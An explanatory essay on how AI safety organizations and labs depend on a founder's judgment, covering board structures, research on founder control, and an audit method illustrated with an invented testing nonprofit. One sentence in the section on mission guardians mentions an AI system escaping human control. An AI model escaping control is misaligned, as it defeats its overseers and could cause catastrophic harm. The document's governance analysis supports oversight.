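# Reducing an AI safety organization's dependence on one founder's judgment

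## What it means to depend on a founder's judgment

Organizations that work on AI safety range from research nonprofits with a handful of staff to companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which build some of the most capable AI systems. Many at both ends of that range still depend on the judgment of their founder or small founding group.

An organization depends on a founder's judgment when its important decisions would go differently without that founder, or when nobody else could make them. Consultants to nonprofits call the chronic form of this dependence founder's syndrome. It can't be judged from job titles alone. A founder may sign every document even though colleagues would have made the same decisions on their own. Another founder may have left office years ago and still get a phone call before each vote. Dependence is not always a defect,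 since the founder of a young organization often does understand the work best. It becomes a problem when the founder's judgment fails and nobody else is in a position to notice or act.

Founders can hold both formal and informal power. Formal power consists of votes, board seats, and rights to appoint, veto or dismiss, all set by law or contract. For example, a founder with 60 percent of a company's votes could respond to two directors who ask to delay a release by replacing them at the next shareholders' meeting. Informal power comes from knowledge, reputation, staff loyalty and ties to funders. If a founder with one of five votes on a charity's board remarks that a report criticizing a large lab isn't ready, her four colleagues might drop it because the two main donors give on account of her reputation. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a May 2026 article in the Arizona State Law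 Journal, the legal scholar Gad Weiss argues that informal power can matter as much as anything in the charter.

### Who can dismiss the leader

In nearly every organization discussed here, a board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Who can remove a founder therefore depends largely on who chooses the board.

A nonprofit has no owners, so its founders must decide at the outset where new directors will come from. According to Brakman Reiser's *Dismembering Civil Society*, most American states let them choose between a board elected by members and a self-perpetuating board, whose directors reappoint themselves and name their successors. Most nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, and the founder or founding group usually picks the first directors. The directors can dismiss the founder by majority vote, but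 they owe their seats to the founder, or to people who did. Nobody inside the organization can dismiss these directors. State attorneys general supervise charities, though Weiss cites research that describes their enforcement as often weak.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC. OpenAI's business arm has been one since October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors. Unless the company arranges otherwise, a PBC's shareholders elect the board and the board can dismiss the chief executive, as in any other company.

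The public purpose gives the public no vote and no right to sue. To ask a court to enforce the balance, plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, a director is protected if the decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) summarizes the first ruling on these duties, in which a Delaware court applied that protection in 2026. The judge found that PBC directors who sell control of the company need not seek only the best price for shareholders. A PBC board may thus put safety ahead of profit, but the corporate form does not require it to. Weiss thinks an ordinary board has most of the same freedom, because judges rarely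 second-guess directors who can plausibly argue that caution is good business.

A trust can also choose directors. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They are mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees with power to put an organization's stated purpose ahead of investors' profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board selects and oversees the chief executive, while the trustees select and remove directors, eventually a majority of them. Trustees who had lost confidence in the chief executive would therefore have to appoint directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to act. A single vacancy can remove the trust appointees' majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted four of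 seven seats for the trust, one of them vacant in October 2026, which left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

Dual-class stock splits a company's shares into classes with unequal votes, usually so that founders keep control after selling most of the company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026 with one vote for each share sold to the public and ten for each share held by Musk and a few insiders. Musk owns about 42 percent of the rights to the company's cash flow but controls more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). On the eve of the listing, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he would also be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. Directors may have the legal power to dismiss such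 a founder, but the founder has the votes to replace them, so in practice dismissal needs the founder's consent. Resigning as chief executive changes little if the founder keeps those votes, as The Irish Times observed in a 2024 article on founder-led companies. In a related arrangement, Anthropic's founders are to receive a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, though according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this voting power does not apply to the election of the trust's directors.

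### Decisions that give little feedback

A safety decision is a choice that changes the chance of serious harm. At a lab, the main ones are whether to release a model, pause a training run, relax a safety rule that has become inconvenient, or withhold a finding about what a model can do. Small nonprofits make them too. One that tests models for dangerous abilities has to decide whether to publish a troubling result, and whether to soften it for the lab that gave it access.

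A founder who has been right about products for ten years will tend to trust the same instincts on safety, and so will the staff, but a product record is weaker evidence of good judgment about safety. A badly set price shows up in sales within months, whereas skipping a safety test probably has no visible effect, because most skipped tests would have found nothing. Even if every release carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, ten releases would pass without one about 82 percent of the time, and a founder could easily read those ten releases as proof of sound judgment.

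When the feedback does arrive, it may be too late to use. A company can withdraw a product that sells badly, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once strangers have downloaded them, or undo an attack someone has already carried out with the model's help.

Outsiders are also poorly placed to correct the decision beforehand. Customers can judge whether a product is useful, but the test results, training logs and near misses stay inside the lab. Weiss considers it impossible for outsiders to verify anything about the risks when a company has not yet built its product. Investors, journalists and judges catch a fair number of bad business decisions, but they have little evidence here. Catching a bad safety decision therefore falls mostly to insiders who can see the evidence and are able to refuse the founder.

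### Why the right to refuse may not be enough

The first source of informal power Weiss describes is money. Venture capitalists fund a startup in stages, so one that is running out of cash has to listen to whoever might fund the next stage, however few board seats that investor holds. Large technology firms have similar power over AI startups because they supply computing power as well as capital.

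Founders have their own leverage, which may come from expertise that nobody else in the company can match, close relationships with staff and partners, or a reputation that attracts capital and recruits. Early investors often back a startup because of its founders and may think it has little value without them. A valuable founder who threatens to leave over a safety policy can therefore endanger the company as much as an investor who threatens to stop funding it. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him within five days under pressure from staff and investors.

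Weiss uses a worked example to show that directors can give way to such pressure without being weak or compromised. In the example, a mission guardian cares only about the net good a product does for society. One safety feature would add 10 units of good. An investor the company cannot do without threatens to withdraw unless the product ships at once, without the feature. If the company closes, the net good is zero.

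| Product's value without / with the feature | Guardian free to choose | Guardian under threat | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 / −5 | Releases nothing (0) | Lets the company close (0) | 0 |
| −5 / 5 | Releases with the feature (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 / 15 | Releases with the feature (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

The guardian gives in only when the product would do some good even without the feature. The reason is respectable, since 5 is better than 0, but this is also where society loses most. The calculation is the same if an irreplaceable founder takes the investor's place. In Weiss's view, only a "fundamentalist" about safety would hold out every time, and such a person would do a different kind of harm by blocking useful products.

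The example somewhat overstates the founder's leverage. It assumes that the threat to leave is credible, though a founder who leaves may also be giving up a life's work and a large shareholding. It also covers only one round, and a guardian known to give in can expect more threats. Even so, a guardian's bargaining position depends on how badly the organization needs the founder. A new voting rule does not change that need, but training a second person to do the founder's work might reduce it.

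### Mistaken, drifting or gone

Founders can fail their organizations in ways that call for different remedies.

A founder may sincerely want to protect the public but misjudge the risk, which Weiss calls a competence problem. Because more integrity would not help, the founder needs colleagues who see the same evidence, have the skill to interpret it and can insist on an answer.

A founder's interests may instead drift away from the mission, which Weiss would call a conflict problem. Money is the obvious cause, but rivalry with another lab or the wish to be the one who builds the technology could also cause it. This founder may understand the danger perfectly, so another briefing won't help. Someone who doesn't share the founder's interests needs the power to block the founder's decisions.

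An organization can also lose its founder suddenly, through death, illness, a quarrel or a better offer. Even if the founder's judgment was excellent until the last day, the organization then has nobody with the authority to sign. It may have no record of why the founder decided things as they did, and independent trustees cannot supply that record afterwards.

Mission guardians are mainly a remedy for drift, because people with no shares have one less reason to cut corners. Weiss doubts that having no shares makes them better judges of risk, which takes both technical skill, to understand how the system works and how it might escape control, and policy skill, to foresee what it could do to society. If an AI system picks targets for nuclear missiles, anyone can see that losing control would be a catastrophe, and the hard question is technical. A program that builds music playlists may have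 simple code but effects on culture that are hard to foresee. On technical questions, a founder who has spent years on the problem will usually know more than a director who attends meetings, so guardians who distrust the founder's motives may block a safe product.

Guardians most need their own view of a product's safety when a founder who stands to profit from it says it is safe, because they cannot easily tell whether the founder is speaking from knowledge or self-interest. They have little reason to doubt the same founder's warning that a product is dangerous, since the warning goes against the founder's financial interest.

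Anthropic's trustees show how hard it is to recruit for both governance and AI safety. In October 2026, *Anthropic上市在即*, from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, listed a global health specialist as chair, alongside former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety among other fields, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it looks to him like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

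Weiss's doubt is strongest for a young company whose founder wrote much of the code, and Weiss accepts that it weakens as a technology matures. In a lab with thousands of employees, the founder also relies on what other people report, and the person who best understands a risk may be a researcher several levels down. Guardians who can hear from that researcher directly do not need to know as much as the founder.

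In practice, error and drift are often hard to separate. A founder who badly wants to ship will give a reassuring test result too much weight, and may never notice. Directors cannot count on knowing which problem they have before they choose a remedy.

Several founders judge more reliably than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. If three people each misjudge one case in ten, independently of each other, a majority of them will be wrong in about 3 cases out of 100. If they learned the field together and trust the same evidence, and so misjudge the same cases, the majority will be wrong in 10 out of 100. With seven co-founders, Anthropic is well protected if one of them falls ill. How well it is protected against a shared mistake depends on how often the founders disagree and what happens when they do.

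## What research says about founder control

Most research on founder control concerns companies, whose performance researchers can measure using share prices. Founder-led companies seem to do well on average, at least for a while, but their results vary more than those of other companies. There is much less research on nonprofits, and none of the main studies of either kind of organization measures safety.

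### Founder's syndrome in nonprofits

Fernsler (2021), in *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain*, defines founder's syndrome as one person's disproportionate power and influence in an organization. That person need not be the founder, and in Fernsler's example he was a charismatic executive director. His board saw no reason to check him because he had made the organization grow. When the board learned of his affair with a subordinate, it asked him to resign but let him propose his successor. He proposed the subordinate, and the board accepted.

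Other writers identify the problem by its symptoms. An article in Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) lists four from the advice literature: the founder treats the organization as personal property, cannot delegate, cannot hand over to a successor, or clings to the original vision when others want to move on. It argues that the diagnosis does more harm than good, because none of these problems is unique to founders. Lawrence Small, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in the mid-2000s, was not a founder but was imperious and unable to delegate from the start. In a 2010 Stanford University survey, slightly more than half of companies could not have named a successor immediately. Some of the literature also treats denial as a symptom, which makes it nearly impossible for a founder to contest the diagnosis.

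According to the article, the only known empirical study of founder's syndrome in nonprofits was a 2002 survey in Colorado by Stephen Block and Steven Rosenberg, which compared the governance of founder-led nonprofits with that of others. Board members had term limits in 31 percent of founder-led organizations and 49 percent of the others. Boards met at least quarterly in 80 percent of founder-led organizations and 87 percent of the others. In both groups, three-quarters of respondents thought that either the executive director or the board chair had the most influence in meetings, but those from founder-led organizations named the executive director more often.

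Founders did better on other questions. Their organizations were more likely to have reviewed the mission in the past year, to have every director take part in meetings, and to send out the agenda in advance. Block and Rosenberg still concluded that there was "considerable truth to some of the rumors and stories" about founder's syndrome, but Nonprofit Quarterly calls the results inconclusive.

The second verdict seems right. The gap in term limits is the most worrying figure, but the founder-led organizations also had smaller budgets, and a small organization may have fewer formal rules whoever runs it. The survey also covered procedures, not the quality of decisions, and a board can receive its agenda on time and attend in full but still agree with everything the founder proposes.

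Somewhat better evidence comes from Japan. *Founder's Syndrome in NPO Business Succession* (Yokoyama, Komuro and Yamamoto, 2023) analyzed questionnaires from 547 nonprofits that had changed leaders. The more influence the founder kept after the handover, the worse the organization fared. Dividing the work among more people reduced the harm if the organization had an established structure and gave its managers less discretion.

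Every organization in the survey had already changed leaders, so this is evidence about founders who stay involved after stepping down, not founders still in charge. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a founder who won't give up control may weaken the successor, but a struggling successor may also keep asking the founder for help.

### Average results in companies

The most favorable evidence for founders comes from *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009), which followed 2,327 large listed American companies from 1992 to 2002. Of these, 361 had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. An investor who put equal amounts into all the founder-led companies, and updated the list each July, would have earned 8.3 percent a year more than a standard benchmark for shares of that kind. The advantage was still 4.4 percent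 a year after Fahlenbrach allowed for industry, company age, the chief executive's shareholding and tenure, and many other characteristics.

Fahlenbrach finds this puzzling because anyone can look up whether a chief executive founded the company, so the share price should already reflect it. One explanation he considers is that founders pursue riskier growth strategies, which paid off in a decade of expansion but might do badly in a recession. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies, covering 1980 to 1991, found no overall effect.

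Selection is also a problem, because a founder who still runs one of the country's largest companies has already succeeded where many founders fail, and boards have less reason to replace a founder whose company is thriving. Fahlenbrach corrected for this when he estimated founders' effect on company value and investment, but not when he calculated the returns.

Among startups, the result is nearly the reverse. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-sciences startups from 2005 to 2012. He gave each startup one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0 percent lower. By that estimate, a startup whose founder kept both kinds of control was worth 31 to 39 percent less than a similar one whose founder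 had given up both. The difference was largest in startups at least three years old.

Wasserman argues that investors, co-founders and experienced managers want a say in return for what they bring, so a founder who refuses to share control gets less of their help. Lew Cirne, the founder of Wily Technology, gave investors three of the five board seats. They replaced him as chief executive, and his successor led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admitted that he could not have done it himself, but at his next company he kept control of the board, even if that meant less growth.

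Only 10 to 20 percent of the companies Wasserman invited each year answered the survey. He also does not claim that causation runs only one way. Investors may compete to fund a startup that already looks valuable and then insist on board seats, so the high value may come before the founder's loss of control.

Fahlenbrach and Wasserman may both be right, because they studied different founders. Wasserman's sample includes people who were good at inventing a product but poor at running a company, many of whom would never have reached Fahlenbrach's sample. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) describes considerable disagreement among researchers over whether founders raise or lower a company's value. Some of the differences may be luck. According to Board Agenda (2021), Bris and Zargari calculated that chief executives of all kinds explain only about 2 percent of the variability in stock returns.

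### The best and the worst results

Average performance can hide differences in how widely results vary. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira examined whether companies with powerful chief executives have more extreme results. They reasoned that people misjudge things in different directions, so decisions that need several people's agreement tend to be compromises. When one person decides, unusually good and unusually bad ideas both go through unchanged. This can happen without anyone being selfish or incompetent.

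Adams and colleagues studied how chief executives' power related to company performance at 336 Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only executive on the board, or also held the other top titles. Having a founder in charge raised the volatility of a company's monthly stock returns by about 22 percent, and accounting profits varied more too. The fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers, and their average returns were spread about twice as widely as those of the fifth with the least powerful. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives did worse on average.

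Volatility might instead be the cause, if volatile companies are more likely to keep their founders as chief executives. To check, Adams and colleagues used the deaths of some founders before 1992. A founder's death rules that person out as chief executive but should not otherwise affect how volatile the company's shares are years later. Using these deaths and the number of founders each company had, they estimated an effect about four times as large as before. This supports the view that having a founder as chief executive makes shares more volatile, but such a large increase also raises the suspicion that companies whose founders have died differ in other ways.

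The effect appeared almost entirely in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, and was virtually absent where products, regulation and heavy equipment leave them few choices. An AI lab that can change its strategy within months presumably belongs in the first group. The finding may not extend to every kind of decision, however, since some later research on acquisitions links powerful chief executives to a narrower range of results.

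The sample probably understates the worst outcomes. Adams and colleagues started from companies in the 1998 Fortune 500, which would exclude any company that a founder had ruined by 1995.

### Founders' votes as a company ages

Studies of dual-class stock look more directly at voting control. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched 563 companies that went public in the United States with dual-class stock to 563 that went public with a single class. Each pair was in the same industry and had similar size, profitability and listing dates. The study compared the companies' Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets.

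At the end of the year in which they listed, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, about 14 percent higher than the average of 2.81 for the companies they were matched with. This premium disappeared after about five years, and the dual-class companies began to trade at a discount seven to nine years after listing. The early premium was larger at companies where a founder, especially a relatively young one, still held a senior post.

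Cremers and colleagues suggest that a founder's vision is most valuable while the company is still carrying it out. Later, the founder tends to sell shares but keep the votes, and so bears less of the financial cost of self-serving decisions. Only about 20 percent of companies corrected this themselves by merging their share classes within ten years of listing.

The study cannot rule out that the high valuation came first, because founders of sought-after companies can insist on extra votes. The result also depends on comparing similar companies. In the raw averages for all 8,277 companies in the wider sample, dual-class companies had lower valuations from the beginning.

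Investors have recently been more willing to accept dual-class share structures. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that technology companies that listed with dual-class stock since 1980 outperformed similar shares by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points.

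Ritter's figures cover three years, well within the period in which Cremers and colleagues also found a premium. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, but Ritter's cannot show what happens when a founder keeps control for fifteen years. Dual-class stock also does not always serve to keep a founder in control. In the part of their sample for which Cremers and colleagues had records, only 52 percent of dual-class companies had a founder in a leading position when they listed.

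Founder-led companies also seem to last longer. Among the companies Cremers and colleagues could trace, about 65 percent of those with a founder in a leading position at listing survived for at least five years, compared with 55 percent of the rest. In *The impact of founder-CEO succession on IPO survival*, Honjo, Ikeda and Kurihara found a similar pattern in about 1,200 companies on Japan's junior stock markets. But survival here means staying on the stock exchange. A company can leave because it fails or because someone buys it, and a founder with enough votes can turn down a buyer.

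### The case for founder control

Power taken from a founder goes to someone else, who may be worse. In a company, that person is often an investor or a manager chosen by investors. Legal scholars who study businesses with a social purpose tend to assume that the founder will protect the purpose, and they worry about what new owners will do. An article in Nonprofit Quarterly calls it odd that writers on nonprofits start from the opposite assumption. The Smithsonian's troubles began when its board hired Lawrence Small to make it more businesslike. The article suggests that a living founder would have objected and been accused of founder's syndrome.

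Founders may also understand the mission in a way that takes years to pass on. The same article argues that a founder with a workable vision should stay until the rest of the organization has learned to think that way, and that founders may leave too early more often than too late. Its example is Steve Jobs, whom Apple forced out in 1985 and later took back. Adams and colleagues warn against drawing lessons about governance from isolated extreme cases, and Jobs is such a case, but the argument does not depend on him. An AI safety nonprofit might have only one person who remembers why it refuses money from the labs it evaluates, and that policy might not last a year after she leaves.

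A founder with enough votes can refuse investors' demands. In its stock filing, Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. According to Lichtenberg, the company also warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anyone who takes that warning seriously has a reason not to want shareholders deciding when a model is ready. Suppose a lab has a finished model that would bring in $1 billion a quarter, and a late test gives an ambiguous result. A hired chief executive who delays the release for six months may lose the job, while a founder who controls the votes can accept the lost revenue.

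Some indirect evidence suggests that founders do think further ahead. When Fahlenbrach compared founders with their successors at the same companies, spending on research and development was higher under the founder by about 22 percent of the sample average. The lower valuations in Wasserman's figures may result from founders turning down money that comes with conditions, and a founder who cares about safety might accept a lower valuation for that reason. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* reports Wasserman's own caution that replacing a founder can raise risk, since venture capitalists may press the company to "swing for the fences."

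These are good reasons to distrust investors, but they support founder control only if the founder's priorities are better. A founder with enough votes to delay a release can also ignore a request for delay. High spending on research is equally consistent with a patient founder and one determined to build the most powerful system first. Founders with voting control also still need money, and as Weiss's example of the indispensable investor showed, someone who can withhold the next round of funding has power without any votes.

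Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the arrangement lets them keep their joint vote. Cremers and colleagues would see this as a warning sign, because the dual-class companies they studied lost value as the gap between votes and ownership widened. But the gap could improve safety, because founders who own less of the company gain less money from a reckless release. They may still want to win the AI race for other reasons.

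### What share prices leave out

All the company studies measure what happened to the company or its shareholders. An unsafe AI system could mainly harm people who own no shares, and a share price reflects that harm only if investors expect the company to pay for it. In this kind of research, a lab that skips a safety test, releases its model early and faces no consequences will look like a success.

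*Patrolling the Securities Laws* cites research in which founder-led companies have lower borrowing costs. Lenders gain nothing extra from spectacular success and care mostly about failure, so this suggests that they don't regard founders as especially likely to ruin a company. But lenders can lose no more than the loan, so they have no reason to charge for damage beyond that.

The studies also measure control mostly by titles, board seats and votes, so they miss much of a founder's informal power. Their results concern founders in office and do not directly measure dependence on a founder's judgment.

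The mechanism behind Adams and colleagues' result probably carries over to safety, because it requires only that people make mistakes and that organizations differ in whether others can correct them. Nobody has shown that founder-led labs make more extreme safety decisions, but there is no obvious reason why one person's errors would average out in safety when they do not in business.

### When the worst outcome is permanent

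An investor who owns shares in fifty founder-led companies can tolerate extreme results, because each failure loses at most the stake in that company and one great success can pay for several failures. The public cannot spread its risk this way. If one lab's model helps someone start an epidemic, useful products from other labs do not undo the deaths.

The benefit of good safety judgment is also limited. A brilliant product decision can make a company a hundred times more valuable, but the best result of a brilliant safety decision is usually that nothing terrible happens. Greater variation in the quality of safety decisions therefore does more harm than good.

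Adams and colleagues draw partly on the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who showed that larger groups accept fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad project does. Suppose a lab considers 100 releases, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and the founder judges each correctly nine times in ten. The founder alone will release, on average, 81 safe models and 1 dangerous one. If a second person with the same accuracy but independent errors also has to agree, the lab will release about 73 safe models and 0.1 dangerous ones. The table counts each safe release as a gain of 1.

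| Harm from one dangerous release | Net result, founder alone | Net result, both must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79 | 72.7 |
| 9 | 72 | 72 |
| 100 | −19 | 62.9 |

If a dangerous release does only twice as much harm as a safe one does good, the founder should decide alone. This may be the normal case in business, where a company can withdraw a bad product, compensate customers and try again. A second opinion becomes worthwhile once a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. Permanent harm is likely to be far above that threshold, because no later correction can limit it.

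A defender of founder control could reply that caution has downsides not included in the table. If a careful lab holds back a safe model, a careless rival may take its customers and influence. Assuming this adds a loss of 1 for each safe model held back, the break-even point rises from 9 to 18, which would change the answer for a moderately harmful product but not for a catastrophe.

The same argument does not justify stopping a founder from pausing work on their own. A lab can resume a training run or release a model later, though it may lose money and fall behind rivals in the meantime. It makes sense to require a second person's agreement before releasing a model or relaxing a safety rule, and to let the founder halt work without anyone's consent.

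A second person, like an extra co-founder, helps only if their mistakes differ from the founder's. Adams and colleagues found that stock returns were less volatile when another executive sat on the board with the chief executive, by about as much as if the company had been 22 years older. The chief executive's involvement in choosing directors made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, so changing who picks them may not bring more people into the decision. Another executive already knows the business and relies less on the chief executive's account.

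## How to measure an organization's dependence on its founder

To find out how much an organization depends on its founder, a director or funder can go through the organization's recent safety decisions, trace where the founder's influence comes from, and ask what would stop if the founder were away for three months. Titles and signatures don't show this dependence.

### The last ten safety decisions

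The audit starts with the last ten safety decisions. They should be consecutive, because a founder who chooses the examples will tend to choose ones that went well. They should include things the organization didn't do, such as a test it skipped or a finding it never published. A small nonprofit may have to go back two years to reach ten. For each decision, the auditor writes down:

- who proposed it
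- who could have blocked it, and under what rule
- who knew the facts from the original evidence, and not only from the founder's summary
- whether anyone changed the founder's mind, and what the founder had wanted before

It helps to ask two people these questions separately. If they disagree about who could have said no, the rule was probably unclear to everyone.

The most useful number in the audit is how many of the founder's proposals someone else both understood and could have stopped, because people can make little use of a veto if they don't know the facts.

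A board is captured when it has the legal power to check a leader but defers in practice. Unanimous votes do not prove capture. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of board meetings and found that directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3 percent of issues. At that rate, ten decisions would pass without any disagreement about 71 percent of the time. But the same boards asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on about as many. In 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. At that rate, a board that meets four times a year would go a whole year without doing any of them only about 2 percent of the time. An auditor will therefore learn more by looking for questions and amendments than by counting votes against.

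This is a rough benchmark. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), NBER's summary of the study, reports that the minutes covered one year at each of nine companies that the Israeli government controlled.

The list of ten decisions shows who made each one, but not what would have happened without the founder. To find out, the auditor can ask two senior colleagues to write down what they would do about each new decision before they hear the founder's view. If their answers match the founder's nine times in ten, the organization depends on the founder less than the list suggests.

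### Where the founder's influence comes from

Votes are the easiest source of influence to check. The auditor reads the charter or bylaws and works out who could remove the founder and who could replace those people. At a company with several classes of shares, such as Anthropic, this takes some arithmetic.

To measure financial dependence, the auditor needs to know how much income the organization would lose if the founder left. A funder is well placed to ask the other funders, who may be more candid with a fellow donor than with the organization.

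Staff loyalty is harder to measure, since few employees will tell an auditor that they would resign if the founder did. The auditor can instead ask what happened to the last three people who openly disagreed with the founder. If all three left within a year, or nobody can think of three, staff probably believe that open disagreement is risky.

A simple way to measure how much an organization's outside relationships depend on its founder is to list who else, in the past six months, has spoken to each lab, regulator and large donor it relies on.

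The Philanthropist's *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance* advises boards to study the daily workflow as well as the organizational chart. One way to study the workflow is to follow a single report from the first test result to publication and note each point at which it waited for the founder. The article also recommends that directors and staff be free to talk to each other without going through the founder. If the founder insists on sitting in on the audit's interviews, directors and staff do not have that freedom.

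### Three months without the founder

The auditor then asks what would stop if nobody could reach the founder for three months, even by phone. The UNC School of Government gives the example of a nonprofit director who took on all the administrative work to spare her staff. When she suddenly fell ill and a foundation asked about overdue reports, nobody else knew how to complete the forms or where the records were.

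Such absences do measurable damage. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive lowered a company's operating profitability by 5.8 percent of the average level. The executive was probably away for more than ten days, because illness usually keeps people off work for longer than the hospital stay itself. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

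The chief executive's absence reduced profit a lot in family firms and firms without a board, where a few people hold most of the power. It also reduced profit in fast-growing businesses and in industries with highly educated staff, a description that fits most AI labs. But the study did not measure safety, and the business school INSEAD describes the companies studied as small and medium-sized.

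The auditor should separate harmless stoppages from dangerous ones. If releases have to wait until the founder returns, the organization loses time and perhaps money, but other people may get hurt if nobody else can withdraw a release or halt a training run. The auditor should also treat staff's predictions of what would stop with some caution. Having the founder take three weeks' holiday without a phone is a better test and is easy to arrange.

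### An invented organization

Tarn Research is an invented nonprofit with 30 staff who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Its founder, Karin Holt, is executive director and one of five board members. A new funder does the audit and writes this list.

| Decision | Who proposed it | Who could have blocked it | Who knew the facts | Did Holt change her mind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a finding about dangerous biology | Holt | Board | Holt, test lead | No |
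| Delay a report at a lab's request | Holt | Nobody | Holt | No |
| Drop an expensive test | Research director | Holt | Both | No |
| Leave an attack method out of a report | Security lead | Holt | Both | Yes |
| Soften the summary of a report | Holt | Nobody | Holt, the report's author | No, though the author objected |
| Accept a lab's limits on testing | Holt | Board | Holt | No |
| Share test questions with a second lab | Holt | Nobody | Holt, two engineers | No |
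| Refuse a test that allowed too little time | Research director | Holt | Both | No |
| Release a testing tool that could help attackers | Holt | Board | Holt, four engineers | No, though an engineer objected |
| Tell a regulator about a lab's near miss | Test lead | Holt | Both | No |

Holt proposed six of the ten decisions, and nobody who knew the facts could have stopped any of the six. The board could have blocked three, but the other directors had heard only her summary. Staff had seen the evidence for four but could not refuse. The funder should worry about this lack of an informed check. The number of proposals alone is not a concern, since Holt may well know the work best.

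Holt changed her mind once, when the security lead persuaded her to leave an attack method out of a report. This is a good sign, because it means staff can argue with her and sometimes win. Two people objected to her own proposals, and neither changed her mind. They may have been wrong, but no director heard about either objection, so Holt alone decided whether they were.

The rest of the audit is mixed. The other directors have the votes to dismiss Holt, but two foundations supply 70 percent of the budget and deal only with her. If she were away for three months, testing and payroll would continue, but agreements with two labs would lapse because only she can sign them. Only she can withdraw the testing tool, so if attackers began to use it in the first week, it would stay online until she returned.

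The funder should worry most about the tool and about the six proposals that nobody was in a position to refuse. Tarn could, in an afternoon, name a second person who can withdraw the tool. Tarn's reliance on two foundations is also a weakness, but it would take years to change and is less likely to hurt anyone outside Tarn.

### Why a second opinion has to be independent

Suppose Tarn responds by giving its research director a veto over releases. Holt alone would approve 10 percent of unsafe releases. If the research director misses the flaw in 40 percent of the unsafe releases Holt approves, the two together will approve 4 percent of all unsafe releases.

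Now suppose the research director defers to Holt half the time. Out of 100 unsafe releases, Holt approves ten. The research director approves five of these without checking and misses the flaw in two of the other five, so seven go out.

The veto also blocks more safe releases. If Holt and the research director each independently block 5 percent of safe releases by mistake, both approve a safe release 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, of the time. The share of safe releases wrongly blocked therefore rises from 5 percent to 9.75 percent.

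A reviewer can also fail without deferring. The research director may check every release carefully but overlook many of the same flaws as Holt because he learned the field from her. If he misses 80 percent of the flaws that she misses, eight unsafe releases in 100 still go out, and he still blocks safe ones at the full rate.

| Who decides | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases wrongly blocked |
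| --- | --- | --- |
| Holt alone | 10% | 5% |
| Holt and an independent reviewer | 4% | 9.75% |
| Holt and a reviewer who defers half the time | 7% | 7.4% |
| Holt and a reviewer with her blind spots | 8% | 9.75% |

Deference halves both the benefit of the veto and the good lost when it blocks safe releases. The main danger is that everyone at Tarn will believe they have the full protection. Shared blind spots make the veto harder to justify. If nine out of ten proposed releases are safe, an independent veto is worthwhile once an unsafe release does about 7 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If the reviewer shares Holt's blind spots, the threshold rises to about 21 times.

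In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) suggest deciding whether a second review is worth having by asking what the organization should do when the two reviewers disagree. The second review is useful if the organization should then reject the project, but pointless if it should go ahead anyway.

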